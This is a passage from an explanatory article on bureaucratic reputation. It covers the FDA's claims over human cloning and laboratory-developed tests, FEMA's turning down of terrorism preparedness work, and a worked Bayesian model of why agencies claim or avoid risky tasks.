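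Price concluded that the FDA's claim to authority over cloning appeared "legally unsupportable". Javitt and Hudson were more sympathetic and thought the FDA could plausibly treat cloning as a form of gene therapy, which people already accepted as the agency's responsibility. The difficulty was that the person affected would not yet exist, but they argued that the 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide birth defects, had implicitly dealt with this.

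Javitt and Hudson are harsher about the FDA's procedure. Federal agencies normally publish proposed rules and invite comments, but the FDA instead used a radio interview and letters. They describe the agency as wanting a result and still looking for a legal theory to support it. By July 1998 the FDA had set up a working group to reconsider its position. In January 2003, according to Kamenetsky's *Who controls clones?*, experts told the President's Council on Bioethics that the agency's claim might not survive in court.

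No court ever had to rule on the claim. Javitt and Hudson judge that it deterred people from attempting human cloning, at least openly, as intended. They also thought would-be cloners were unlikely to sue. Congress didn't settle the matter either, because its members could not agree on whether to ban cloning for research as well as for reproduction. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that a 2007 bill failed in the House by 204 votes to 213.

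Claiming authority over human cloning created little work for the FDA and little opposition. The agency had no successful technique to evaluate and no industry to inspect, and the people the claim threatened were few and unpopular. The FDA also got credit for preventing human cloning, which might not have happened anyway, since most cloned animal embryos died before birth and nobody had shown that the method could produce a living human.

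### A claim that failed in court

The FDA's claim over laboratory-developed tests had a very different outcome. These are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, unlike the kits that companies sell. Examples from the Congressional Research Service include some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening.

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976. Laboratories then mostly made their own tests in small numbers for patients in their own hospital, and the FDA did not enforce the device rules for these tests. In 1988 Congress strengthened a separate system for supervising laboratories, which is administered by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes. CMS checks the quality of a laboratory's work and the qualifications of its staff, but not whether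 a test result accurately indicates anything about a patient's illness.

Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* traces what followed. The FDA suggested in a 1992 draft that the tests might be devices, but dropped the draft when laboratories objected. It repeated the suggestion in 1996 and 1997 while choosing not to enforce the rules. In 2010, a few months after Maor's article appeared, it said it was reconsidering that choice, and in 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. A House committee told it in 2016 to stop and work with Congress on a new law. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

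For a long time, the FDA asserted authority over the tests without using it. This position lets officials point to their authority if a rival tries to expand, without having to review thousands of tests. But if a bad test harms someone, they have already said that they could have acted.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule that treated all these tests as medical devices. By then laboratories were marketing complex genetic tests nationwide, and the agency cited evidence that some tests gave inaccurate results that could lead to missed diagnoses or the wrong treatment. This resembles Maor's first situation, except that the evidence had built up over many years without a single alarming event. The agency expected the rule to affect about 79,000 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and to cost more than $1 billion a year.

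The laboratories' trade association, which represents Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp among others, sued within weeks. On 31 March 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule nationwide. Judge Sean Jordan held that a device is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service. He compared the test to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is.

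The FDA's earlier restraint counted against it in court. The agency said it had claimed this authority continuously since 1977, but the court found no such claim before 1992. The FDA's position also implied that laboratories had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's choice not to enforce it, which the judge found implausible. If an agency waits until its reputation is at stake before claiming a technology, a court may therefore treat its years of silence as evidence against the claim.

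A change in the law also hurt the FDA. Until June 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old practice. All four claims that Maor studied date from before the ruling, when an agency that stretched an old statute had a better chance of winning in court.

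### What the FDA did after losing

The government did not appeal. Levenson (2025) attributes the decision to the Department of Health and Human Services, so it may not show what the FDA's own staff wanted. The administration had also changed since the rule came out, and Papagiannopoulos notes that the new administration was sceptical of broad federal regulation.

In September 2025 the agency removed the rule's wording from its regulations, giving up a rule whose benefits exceeded its costs by the agency's own central estimates. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that the country would save about $1.4 billion a year in costs and lose about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, although the ranges around both figures are wide and partly overlap.

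The FDA kept narrower claims. Akin Gump's *Self‑Collection Kits In The Crosshairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency published warning letters to four companies selling HIV tests. The letters targeted the cards customers use to collect a drop of blood at home, which are physical objects even on the Texas court's reading. The FDA also still asserts authority over test components, kits and some software, though Mondaq's *Oversight Of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* describes its enforcement as limited and suggests it may be wary of another lawsuit.

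Meanwhile, CMS has become more prominent. According to Mondaq, some policymakers now favour regulating the tests through the system CMS already runs. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for public comment on possible changes to the laboratory rules (Vela, 2026, *A Road Map To Modernizing Clinical Lab Regulations*). A failed claim can thus leave a rival in a stronger position than if the agency had never made it.

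This case differs from cloning largely in who stood to lose. The cloning claim had a weaker, or at least less developed, legal argument, but it survived because it threatened a few people whom almost nobody wanted to defend. The rule on laboratory tests imposed large costs on an established industry with the money to sue. Officials weighing a claim therefore need to consider who would challenge it as well as how well the statute fits.

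### How much four claims can show

Maor compares the FDA's responses to several technologies, so the agency's statutes and general reputation stay roughly constant. He can also look at timing within each case. The FDA was silent about human cloning for most of a year after Dolly and spoke within days of Seed's announcement, so an explanation has to account for what changed in between. In 1983 the FDA refused to stretch its definitions to cover organs, but it later stretched them to cover cloning, which suggests that the wording of the law did not determine which technologies it claimed.

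Studying only the FDA limits how far the results apply. Another agency might hear equally alarming news and stay quiet, because it lacks the FDA's veto and broadly worded statutes, and because nobody would think to blame it.

A verbal model is also hard to test strictly. Maor's prediction depends on whether an agency's reputation is "at stake", and a researcher may be tempted to conclude that it was because the agency made a claim. To avoid this, the researcher would need to decide in advance how serious the news must be, or how far a rival must go, for a reputation to count as at stake. The date of a claim can also be uncertain. The FDA dates its claim over laboratory tests to 1977, but the court dated it to 1992, and a researcher may find a different event just before the claim depending on which date they use.

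The largest weakness is that all four cases ended in a claim. Maor argues that warnings or rivals make a claim more likely. The cases can show that these came before the FDA spoke, but testing the argument also requires knowing how often they occurred and no claim followed. If the FDA had received equally alarming news about twenty other technologies over the same years and said nothing about any of them, the four histories would be the same, but the news would be a poor predictor of a claim. Such silences are difficult to study because an agency that decides to leave a technology alone rarely announces it. The 1983 statement on organs exists only because a House subcommittee was holding a hearing.

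## When an agency avoids or gives up a task

Agencies rarely announce that they have left a problem alone, but a few have turned down work on the record. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) repeatedly asked to be relieved of planning railway mergers. In the 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters, declined to train local police and fire crews for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

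### Four reasons to stay away

An agency may avoid a task because the public would notice failure but not success. In *Problems of Preparedness*, Falkenrath (2000) calls preparing American cities for terrorism "essentially a no-win proposition". If no attack comes, the programme looks like a waste of money. If one comes, the public judges the programme while people are dying. Hurricane relief is better for an agency's reputation because hurricanes come often and television crews can film the supply trucks arriving.

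Other tasks would blur what an agency is known for. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had this difficulty with the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to get banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods they serve. According to the conference paper *Broken Promises*, the Federal Reserve's staff saw their organization as neutral, impersonal and efficient, but the law required them to deal closely with communities, enter into conflicts and pursue justice. The paper is about identity, which is what staff believe about their organization, while reputation is what outsiders believe. But the two are connected, because outsiders who valued the Federal Reserve's neutrality might trust it less after seeing it take sides.

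A task can also anger an audience that the agency needs. A national merger plan would specify which railways could merge, so almost any version would upset some of the companies the ICC dealt with every day. Financial regulators face similar pressure. James (2022), in *Ideas Learning and Reputation*, compares American rules for banks and asset managers between 2008 and 2018. He argues that the rules' strictness depended on what regulators thought regulation was for, combined with how politicians, industry and civil society groups put pressure on the regulators' reputations. Before a crash, when few voters are thinking about bank failures, most of that pressure probably comes from the industry.

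Finally, new work can take staff and equipment away from the work that earned the agency its reputation. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, FEMA owned advanced satellite phones, but its national security division controlled them. The hurricane team's communications were down, so it bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack, according to a Hoover Institution essay.

The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. Extra money would ease a staff shortage, but it would not make a no-win task winnable or placate an angry industry.

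### FEMA's attempt to become a security agency

The most detailed study of avoidance is political scientist Patrick Roberts's work on FEMA, in a 2004 conference paper and a 2006 journal article. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, the 2004 paper, draws on archives, newspaper editorials and 29 interviews, mostly with current and former FEMA staff and other emergency managers.

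President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining more than 100 programmes, some for natural disasters and others for civil defence against nuclear attack. Louis Giuffrida, who became director in 1981, wanted it to be a "junior CIA or FBI", as one colleague put it. His deputy wrote a memo that included plans for martial law, under which FEMA would run the country during a national crisis. Giuffrida also claimed a role in guarding against terrorism at the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles. The attorney general objected that FEMA was exceeding its proper function. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

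This episode counts against the simple form of reputation theory, in which agencies seek tasks that would show their competence. FEMA claimed national security work even though it lacked the money, expertise and political influence to do it. Giuffrida was personally interested in the subject, and so was the president. FEMA also had little reputation to lose, which may have made the risk seem small.

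FEMA's ordinary work was going badly too. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, a South Carolina senator called its staff "a bunch of bureaucratic jackasses". Three days after Hurricane Andrew struck, Dade County's emergency director held a press conference to ask where the federal help was. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the agency.

In 1993 the National Academy of Public Administration reported that about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, went to national security emergencies. It recommended shifting FEMA's emphasis to domestic disasters. William Cumming, a lawyer who had worked at FEMA since its creation, disagreed with the diagnosis. He told Roberts that FEMA had let its security equipment be used in disasters since 1984, and that the secretive security staff were an easy scapegoat for an agency with too little money to do both jobs.

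### How Witt rebuilt the agency around natural disasters

James Lee Witt, a former county judge who had directed emergency services in Arkansas, took over FEMA in April 1993. He organized it around "all hazards", which gave priority to programmes that would help in any kind of disaster. In practice this favoured floods and storms, because skills such as evacuation and damage assessment carry over easily from one natural disaster to another.

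Witt closed the national security directorate and kept a small office for preserving government functions in wartime. He reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff, and nearly 40% of the employees with security clearances lost them. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994, and almost $200 million a year moved from defence-related work to natural disasters and all-hazards programmes. FEMA also responded faster. In August 1993 it sent twelve trailer-loads of supplies to North Carolina before Hurricane Emily arrived. Previously, it would have waited for the state to ask.

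Witt made himself useful to leading politicians, whereas Pinchot had built support that let him defy them. Witt visited Pete Stark, a congressman who had introduced a bill to abolish FEMA, and asked for a year to fix the agency. He called every member of Congress from the nine states affected by the Midwestern floods of 1993. Politicians found that quick disaster relief won them gratitude at home, and President Bill Clinton was soon saying that FEMA might be the most popular agency in the federal government.

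Roberts cautions that FEMA may not have earned all of this popularity. Clinton declared more disasters than his predecessors, so more places received money, and Witt was lucky that no catastrophic disaster struck during his eight years. Roberts also cites research finding that states important to the president's re-election were more likely to get a disaster declaration. FEMA was doing a better job, but nobody has worked out how much of its improved reputation was due to that.

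### Turning down terrorism work

Until the mid-1990s Witt and the politicians mostly wanted the same thing, so it is hard to say whether FEMA had any autonomy in Carpenter's sense. Terrorism is a better test. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, officials in the White House and elsewhere wanted FEMA to do more about terrorism.

In 1996 Congress told the Defense Department to train and equip cities for such attacks. The record of a later U.S. House hearing shows that Congress also authorized FEMA and the Justice Department to strengthen local police and fire departments. FEMA declined the chance to train the police and fire crews, according to Roberts, so the Defense and Justice departments ran the programmes.

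Accounts conflict about the reason. A former civil defence official told Roberts that he twice asked Witt to take on the training, and that Witt refused because he thought FEMA lacked the resources to do it adequately, though it had the authority. The Hoover essay says Witt thought the threat was too unpredictable for FEMA to address effectively. Witt told Roberts that he had asked Attorney General Janet Reno to move the Justice Department's preparedness office to FEMA, and that she refused.

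Both men could be right if they were describing different moments. Witt may have turned down a new duty that came without enough money, then later asked for an established office that had its own budget. His advice to his successor to bring the office into FEMA fits this reading. If this reading is correct, he worried more about draining his staff than about blurring FEMA's image as a disaster agency.

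A written exchange from 1996 is more reliable than later recollections. In October, Richard Clarke, who worked on counterterrorism at the National Security Council, asked FEMA what kept it from doing more to prepare for attacks. FEMA's general counsel replied in November that the agency generally had no authority to spend money on preparedness before a disaster threatened. He added that other agencies with terrorism duties should request their own funding.

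Witt liked to point out that FEMA had responded to more than 500 emergencies and major disasters in the 1990s, and that only two involved terrorism. Counting past events is a sensible way to decide where most staff should work, but it is a poor guide to the harm one very large attack could do.

His choices also limited what later officials could do. Between 1998 and 2001 a national security panel, the Hart-Rudman Commission, looked for an agency to build domestic security around. It considered FEMA the natural candidate but found that the agency's culture and capabilities were no longer adequate. An agency that avoids a task for long enough may become unable to do it, and its refusal then seems to reflect inability rather than choice.

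### What happened after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 put FEMA under the kind of pressure that had overwhelmed its predecessors. The civil defence agencies of the 1950s were supposed to deal with both natural disasters and nuclear attack, but as fear of the Soviet Union grew, they worked almost entirely on nuclear attack. They didn't have a strong reputation to help them resist. Roberts argues that FEMA had a strong reputation by 2001 and could therefore keep its focus on natural disasters.

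His main evidence is what happened to a new national response plan. FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, and the White House and the department's leaders asked for an entirely new approach. The first draft, in May 2003, was 53 pages long and treated natural disasters as one of five kinds of emergency, alongside terrorism and civil unrest. State and local officials reacted badly, and the planners then wrote an 11-page version that kept the all-hazards approach and added terrorism to it.

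This fits the theory, since an audience that valued FEMA's existing work defended the agency. But the state and local officials also had a simpler motive, because they had already invested in the old plans and procedures, and replacing them would have taken time and money whatever they thought of FEMA.

An earlier dispute shows that giving up a task can hurt an agency as much as taking one on. Joe Allbaugh, whom President George W. Bush appointed in 2001, cancelled Project Impact, a programme that helped communities reduce damage from disasters. An earthquake then shook Seattle, one of the programme's model communities, and the mayor said on national television that the city had suffered so little damage because of Project Impact. Staff and local officials protested the cancellation, and Congress restored the money.

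FEMA kept its mission after losing much of its ability to carry it out. It no longer reported directly to the president, and by 2003 it had lost many experienced staff. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal help came late and was badly coordinated. According to the Hoover essay, the focus on terrorism had not reduced funding for natural disasters, since grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. The essay attributes the failure more to inexperienced leaders, the transfer of preparedness grants to another part of the department, and states and cities that had planned for attacks and neglected storms. Roberts had warned in 2004 that FEMA was losing the political connections its reputation depended on. Katrina suggests that a reputation can protect an agency's mission for a few years but can't make up for the loss of staff.

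### Tasks that regulators neglected before the 2008 crisis

FEMA's leaders knowingly turned work down, but agencies can also neglect a task they already have without anyone deciding to. *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks* (Gilad 2015) examines this with examples from financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Regulators can't attend equally to all their tasks, so they have to set priorities and may overlook serious problems. In Gilad's model, what an agency attends to depends on how public and political pressure interacts with the agency's distinctive identity.

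If a regulator's response depends on its identity as well as on outside pressure, two regulators facing the same complaints may respond differently. Suppose newspapers complain that banks are selling unsuitable insurance. A regulator whose staff see themselves as protectors of consumers will probably act quickly, while one whose staff see their job as keeping banks solvent may leave the complaints to someone else. During a boom, hardly anyone complains that banks hold too little capital, so whether a regulator works on that problem depends heavily on whether its staff regard it as central to their job.

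The 2008 financial crisis is an example of the harm such neglect can do. A regulator like Britain's Financial Services Authority can't easily blame a lack of legal authority, because supervising banks was already its job. But neglect is weak evidence that an agency was deliberately protecting its reputation, since officials may simply have failed to see the danger.

### Cooperation and turf

An agency may be happy to do a task alone but reluctant to share it. Rimkutė notes that *Friend or foe?*, a 2016 article by Madalina Busuioc, uses reputation theory to explain why cooperation is so patchy in the European Union's many-layered system of government. The argument depends on reputational uniqueness, which means being known for a contribution that no other agency makes. If two agencies pool their information and staff, outsiders may not be able to tell what each contributes, and a politician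 looking for savings may ask why both exist. Officials therefore have a reason to limit cooperation with an agency whose work resembles their own, even when cooperating would help the public. They have much less to fear from working with an agency that does something different.

FEMA's dealings with the Justice Department fit this account. Witt said that a joint programme with the FBI to train local crews failed because it was buried inside the Justice Department, and that the department then refused to hand over its preparedness office. After 2001, FEMA defended its own turf. Its director, Michael Brown, opposed moving preparedness grants to another part of Homeland Security, warning that this would cut FEMA off from its core functions and damage its relationships with the states.

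The grants were worth billions of dollars, so Brown would have had reason to fight for them even if he cared only about the size of his budget. A case in which agencies failed to cooperate even though no money was at stake would be better evidence for Busuioc's explanation.

### Avoiding part of a task

The ICC asked openly to be rid of its duty, but agencies also have quieter ways to keep a task at a distance.

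An agency can avoid a task by accepting the title and changing little else. A 1997 addition to the federal response plan gave the FBI responsibility for managing a terrorist crisis and FEMA responsibility for dealing with its consequences. FEMA now had a formal role in responding to terrorism, but it made no major changes to its organization. If an attack came, FEMA would have to answer for a job it had barely prepared for, so accepting a title without resources can be riskier than refusing the task outright.

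Agencies can also study a problem for years, as the ICC did before it adopted a merger plan. Studies are useful when officials do not know what to do. They look more like avoidance when one study leads only to another, or when officials already have the information they say they are waiting for.

An agency can define a problem narrowly to keep only the part that suits it, as the FDA did when it claimed responsibility only for the safety of human cloning. FEMA formally used a broad definition, "all hazards," which included terrorism, but one longtime employee complained that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others."

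Deferring to another body works best when that body has a plausible claim to the subject, as the bioethics commission had to human cloning. FEMA similarly deferred to other agencies on terrorism when it advised Clarke that they should request their own funds. But the other body may also be waiting for someone else to act.

### Telling avoidance from lack of money, law or permission

All of this behaviour can have an innocent explanation. The agency may lack the money to do the work, the law may not allow it, or someone higher up may have said no. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains FEMA's record this way, saying that FEMA never received the resources to prepare for disasters on the scale of Katrina and never controlled all the grants and training for terrorism preparedness.

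An agency that wants a task but lacks the money will usually ask for more, as the Post Office did when it requested millions for rural delivery. Officials who plead poverty are suspicious if they never asked for money or if they had already moved the relevant staff elsewhere. FEMA, for example, was short of people for terrorism work in 1996 partly because its director, Witt, had reassigned more than 100 security staff, though he did so on expert advice and with the support of Congress.

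An agency's legal excuse is easier to judge if the agency has interpreted its powers in other cases. In 1993 Witt read FEMA's statutes broadly enough to send supplies before a hurricane struck. Three years later FEMA's lawyer told Clarke that it generally could not spend money ahead of a threat. This suggests that FEMA read its powers more broadly when it wanted to act, but the comparison is not conclusive, because an approaching hurricane is a specific threat and Clarke was asking about terrorism more generally. Roberts thinks the law would have allowed earlier directors to do more in both fields, and that they held back because they lacked resources.

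Permission is the hardest to check from outside, since a superior can block an agency in a private conversation. If Reno did refuse to give up the preparedness office, FEMA was not avoiding that part of the work. Records made at the time help, and so does a change of leadership, because an agency that takes up the task as soon as the superior leaves was probably willing all along.

The ICC passes these tests more clearly than FEMA does, because it had the legal authority and itself made the requests to Congress, though its motive remains uncertain. FEMA's record on terrorism is mixed because its staff shortage was real, even if FEMA partly caused it. The financial regulators had the authority, but it is unclear whether they avoided the task deliberately.

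The best example of FEMA turning down a task may be one unrelated to terrorism. Witt told Roberts that two powerful senators, Ted Stevens and Robert Byrd, called to say they wanted to write a bill putting the US foreign aid agency under him, because of problems in Bosnia. He asked them not to. The bill would have supplied the legal authority, and the offer came from Congress, which controls the money. An official who mainly wanted a bigger agency would have accepted. However, Witt is the only source for the story, and he told it after leaving office, when he had nothing to lose by sounding modest about his ambitions.

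## A worked model of the choice to claim or avoid

Falkenrath's remark that preparing for terrorism is a no-win proposition does not fully explain why an agency would avoid a rare danger, even if a disaster would ruin the agency's reputation and a quiet year would do almost nothing for it. The simple model below shows why. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real agency.

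### How a disaster changes an agency's reputation

Suppose an agency takes responsibility for preventing some kind of disaster. One audience, say the legislature, thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the agency is competent at this work. Each year, a disaster has a 1% chance of happening if the agency is competent and a 2% chance if it is not.

At the end of the year, the legislature updates its belief that the agency is competent using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Suppose there were 20,000 agencies like this one, half of them competent. In a given year, about 100 competent agencies and 200 incompetent ones would have a disaster. A third of the agencies with a disaster are competent, so a disaster lowers the legislature's belief from 0.5 to 0.333. Of the 19,700 agencies with a quiet year, 9,900 are competent, so a quiet year raises the belief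 to only about 0.503. After a single disaster, the agency would need 69 quiet years in a row to bring the belief back to 0.5.

But the disaster probably won't happen. Its overall chance is 1.5%, so the belief that officials should expect at the end of the year is:

(0.015 × 0.333) + (0.985 × 0.503) = 0.5

Without rounding, the answer is exactly 0.5, because the unlikely large fall and the very likely small rise cancel out. Other numbers would also cancel out, as long as officials and the legislature agree about the odds. If legislators expected to think less of the agency next year, they would have a reason to think less of it now.

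An agency that cared only about its average reputation would therefore have no reason to avoid the task. Falkenrath's point is slightly stronger if the public ignores quiet years, because the belief then stays at 0.5 after a quiet year and the expected belief falls to 0.4975. Other benefits of the task could easily outweigh this very small loss.

### Why avoidance needs a further premise

Political scientists have noticed a similar gap in informal accounts of avoidance. James Q. Wilson observed in 1989 that even agencies that like to grow often avoid new work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation resisted joining narcotics investigations, and the US Navy neglected the transport of troops and equipment by sea, although both tasks were close to what the agencies already did and could have brought in money. One of Wilson's explanations was that new tasks create new ways to fail. Ting (2002) replies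 in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* that failure is certainly bad for an agency, but that we can't tell whether the agency would resist a task without knowing what punishment would follow failure.

Suppose politicians strip an agency of important powers once their belief in its competence falls below 0.4. A year without a disaster brings no reward, but one disaster lowers the belief to 0.333, and the agency loses those powers. If officials value the powers at 100 points and the chance of a disaster is 1.5% a year, claiming the task brings an average loss of 1.5 points a year, which gives them a reason to avoid the task.

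A threshold can also have the opposite effect. If Congress gave extra money to any agency it rated above 0.502, an agency would qualify after one quiet year and would have a 98.5% chance of getting the money. The task would then be attractive because disasters are rare. Whether an agency avoids a dangerous task depends on the rating at which politicians start to treat the agency very differently.

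Economists have found other premises that would also produce avoidance. They study the problem in terms of career concerns, which are incentives that arise without an explicit contract. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) describes people trying to influence how the market assesses their future productivity. Holmstrom (1999), in a paper written in 1982, applied the idea to a manager who picks investments for a company. Nobody knows how talented the manager is, and each success or failure changes what other employers would pay.

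In Holmstrom's model, as in the model of the agency, the expected opinion of a manager's talent after any project equals the opinion before it. If pay rises in proportion to that opinion, a manager who doesn't mind risk is happy to propose whichever project is best for the company. A manager who dislikes risk would rather not invest at all and can say that no worthwhile project came up, which the company can't disprove. Officials who dislike risk might avoid a task for the same reason, even without a threshold.

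The manager especially dislikes projects that would reveal talent clearly, and prefers ones where a failure could have an outside cause. The agency model behaves the same way. If a competent agency could reduce the yearly risk only from 2% to 1.9%, a disaster would lower the legislature's belief that the agency is competent to just 0.487, well above the threshold. If a competent agency could reduce the risk to 0.1%, a disaster would lower that belief to about 0.05. A disaster therefore damages an agency's reputation most on tasks where its competence matters most, although a competent agency would also have fewer disasters on those tasks.

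In another of Holmstrom's examples, even a manager who doesn't mind risk becomes too cautious. The manager privately knows how promising a project is but can't prove it. If a doubtful project fails, the company judges the failure as though the project had been as promising as the average one managers choose. The manager therefore drops the most doubtful projects. This raises the average quality of the remaining ones, so the company judges failures more harshly, and the manager drops still more projects until none are left. Officials could be in a similar position if they know that a danger is harder to control than the public believes but can't show it.

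In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected mathematical errors in a part of Holmstrom's paper that comes before the investment examples, and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

### The cost of leaving a problem alone

So far, the model has assumed that the agency loses nothing by avoiding the task. In practice, people may blame an agency for a disaster even if it never claimed the task. Let the blame share w run from 0, where nobody blames such an agency, to 1, where people blame it as much as if it had claimed the task.

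If a problem nobody owns is as dangerous as one handled by an incompetent agency, the chance of a disaster is 2% a year. The agency then loses 2w points a year if it avoids the task and 1.5 points if it claims it. Claiming the task may also bring gains, such as a bigger budget, a more distinctive role, or the satisfaction of protecting people. The agency should claim the task if those gains, minus any other losses, come to more than 1.5 − 2w.

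| Blame share (w) | Yearly cost of avoiding | Yearly gains needed to justify a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | more than 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | more than 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | more than 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | more than −0.5 |

With a blame share of 1, an agency should claim the task even at a net loss of up to half a point a year. With a blame share of 0, it may refuse even though the public would be safer if it accepted. An owner of average ability cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 2% to 1.5%, but the country gets most of the benefit, while the agency bears the loss if a disaster happens anyway.

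The formula assumes that the agency does some work after making its claim. If it claims responsibility and then does nothing, the risk stays at 2% and it takes all the blame, so it loses 2 points a year. That is worse than a real claim, and worse than silence unless its blame share is already 1. An empty claim makes sense only if it saves a lot of money or keeps a rival away, as the FDA's long-unused authority over laboratory tests may have done.

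### Warnings and rivals

The triggers that Maor identified, news of serious harm and a rival regulator's moves, change different parts of this calculation. An agency with a blame share of 0.25 would need to gain more than 1.0 points a year from a task to claim it, so it avoids a task that would bring only 0.8.

Suppose that news of the danger makes people ask why the agency is doing nothing, and its blame share rises to 0.5. It then needs gains of only 0.5, and it claims the task. But the same news may show that the danger is greater than anyone thought. If the chance of a disaster doubles no matter who is in charge, the gains needed double to 3 − 4w. At a blame share of 0.5, the agency would need more than 1.0 and would still stay away.

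In the model, news of greater danger therefore discourages an agency from claiming a task unless the blame share is already above 0.75 or the news also makes silence harder to defend. This may help explain why the FDA claimed authority over human cloning only after Richard Seed's announcement made the agency's silence harder to defend.

A rival that neglects its official duty can raise a better-known agency's share of the blame, which makes that agency more likely to claim the task. A rival that takes over the problem has the opposite effect. If people would blame the rival alone, the agency's blame share falls to 0 and it needs gains of more than 1.5 to justify a claim, so officials who only wanted to escape blame should welcome the rival.

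Maor expects this kind of rival to provoke a claim, but it will do so only if it threatens something else the agency values. Suppose the agency would lose part of its distinctive role, worth 1 point a year. Keeping the rival out then raises the agency's gains from 0.8 to 1.8, and it claims the task. Researchers could use this difference to separate the two motives. An agency that fights a capable rival over a dangerous, thankless task is probably protecting its uniqueness or its budget, since letting the rival take the task would have relieved it of blame.

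### Agencies with much or little to lose

The threshold of 0.4 matters because one disaster is enough to push politicians' belief below it. If they waited until their belief fell below 0.3, the agency would keep its powers after one disaster and lose them after a second, which would lower the belief to 0.2. For the first few years, the agency would then lose almost nothing by claiming the task.

A trusted agency has a similar cushion. If the legislature's belief starts at 0.8, one disaster lowers it to 0.667, a second lowers it to 0.5, and only a third disaster takes it below 0.4. But politicians may expect more from an agency they admire. If they would punish it once their belief fell below 0.7, a single disaster would again be enough. The agency may also lack this cushion if the task is unlike the work that people trust it to do.

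Agencies also differ in how much politicians could take from them. An agency with powers worth 300 points at risk needs a gain of more than 4.5 − 6w points to justify a claim, while one with 20 points at risk needs more than 0.3 − 0.4w. At a blame share (w) of 0.25, the thresholds are 3 points and 0.2 points. This fits the history of FEMA, which sought national security work under Giuffrida and turned down terrorism training after the agency had become popular under Witt.

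At a high blame share the pattern reverses. When w is 0.9, the agency with 300 points at risk should accept the task even at a net loss of almost 0.9 points a year, because staying silent puts so much of its reputation at risk. The agency with 20 points at risk would accept only if the net loss were less than 0.06 points a year. An agency with a lot to lose is therefore cautious about problems that people regard as someone else's, but eager to claim those it would be blamed for anyway.

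### When officials know their own ability

In the model so far, officials know no more about their agency's competence than the legislature does. If they instead know whether their agency is competent, a competent agency expects a 1% chance of disaster and claims the task only if its gains exceed 1 − 2w. An incompetent agency expects a 2% chance and needs gains above 2 − 2w. With a blame share (w) of 0.25 and gains of 0.8, only the competent agency claims the task.

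This arrangement would not last. Once legislators noticed that only competent agencies claim such tasks, they would treat a claim as proof of competence, which would give incompetent agencies a reason to claim the tasks too.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models this kind of reasoning for regulators of electricity companies. A regulator can be tough and seek a cut in a company's rates, or be generous and do nothing. Toughness is right if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows its own costs, but the regulator sees only an imperfect signal of them, and able regulators get better signals. The company threatens to publicize a tough decision if it is mistaken, but keeps quiet about generous ones.

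Able regulators don't mind this, because it gives them a chance to show their skill. Less able ones do mind, and if they care enough about their reputation they sometimes choose generosity even when the signal favours toughness. They can't always be generous, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as a sign of ability, and a less able regulator would gain by making one. If outsiders could judge generous decisions as easily as tough ones, generosity would no longer hide a lack of ability, and less able regulators would follow their signals. A blame share of 1 has a similar effect in the agency model, because avoiding the task no longer protects the agency.

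Leaver tested the idea on American state commissions that regulate electricity companies. She reasoned that commissioners with short terms worry more about what future employers and professional peers think of them, and so would start fewer rate reviews when costs are falling, which is when a review would help customers. The rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour, predicts that commissioners with long terms would start fewer of these reviews, because companies have more time to build corrupt relationships with them.

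The results supported her explanation. At the lowest level of operating costs, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms, while at the highest level there was no difference. Household prices were also about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each additional year of term. However, the commissioners Leaver studied already had the task, so her data show how fear of criticism can discourage visible action within a job, but not whether it leads an agency to refuse a new task.

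### What the legislature can change

The worked model treats the agency's other gains as fixed, but legislators can increase them. In Ting's model, the legislature decides whether to give two tasks to one agency or to separate agencies, and then sets budgets and rewards. The rewards could be non-monetary, such as lighter oversight or more freedom in running a programme. If the legislature wants more effort than the agency would choose, it may do best to give both tasks to one agency and reserve a large reward for success at both. A reluctant agency then risks losing the reward for its familiar work if it neglects the new task.

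*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, a companion paper by Dewatripont and colleagues, finds that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy. So a task that blurs an agency's purpose has another drawback, separate from the 1.5 points for the risk of disaster.

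### Many audiences and no single type

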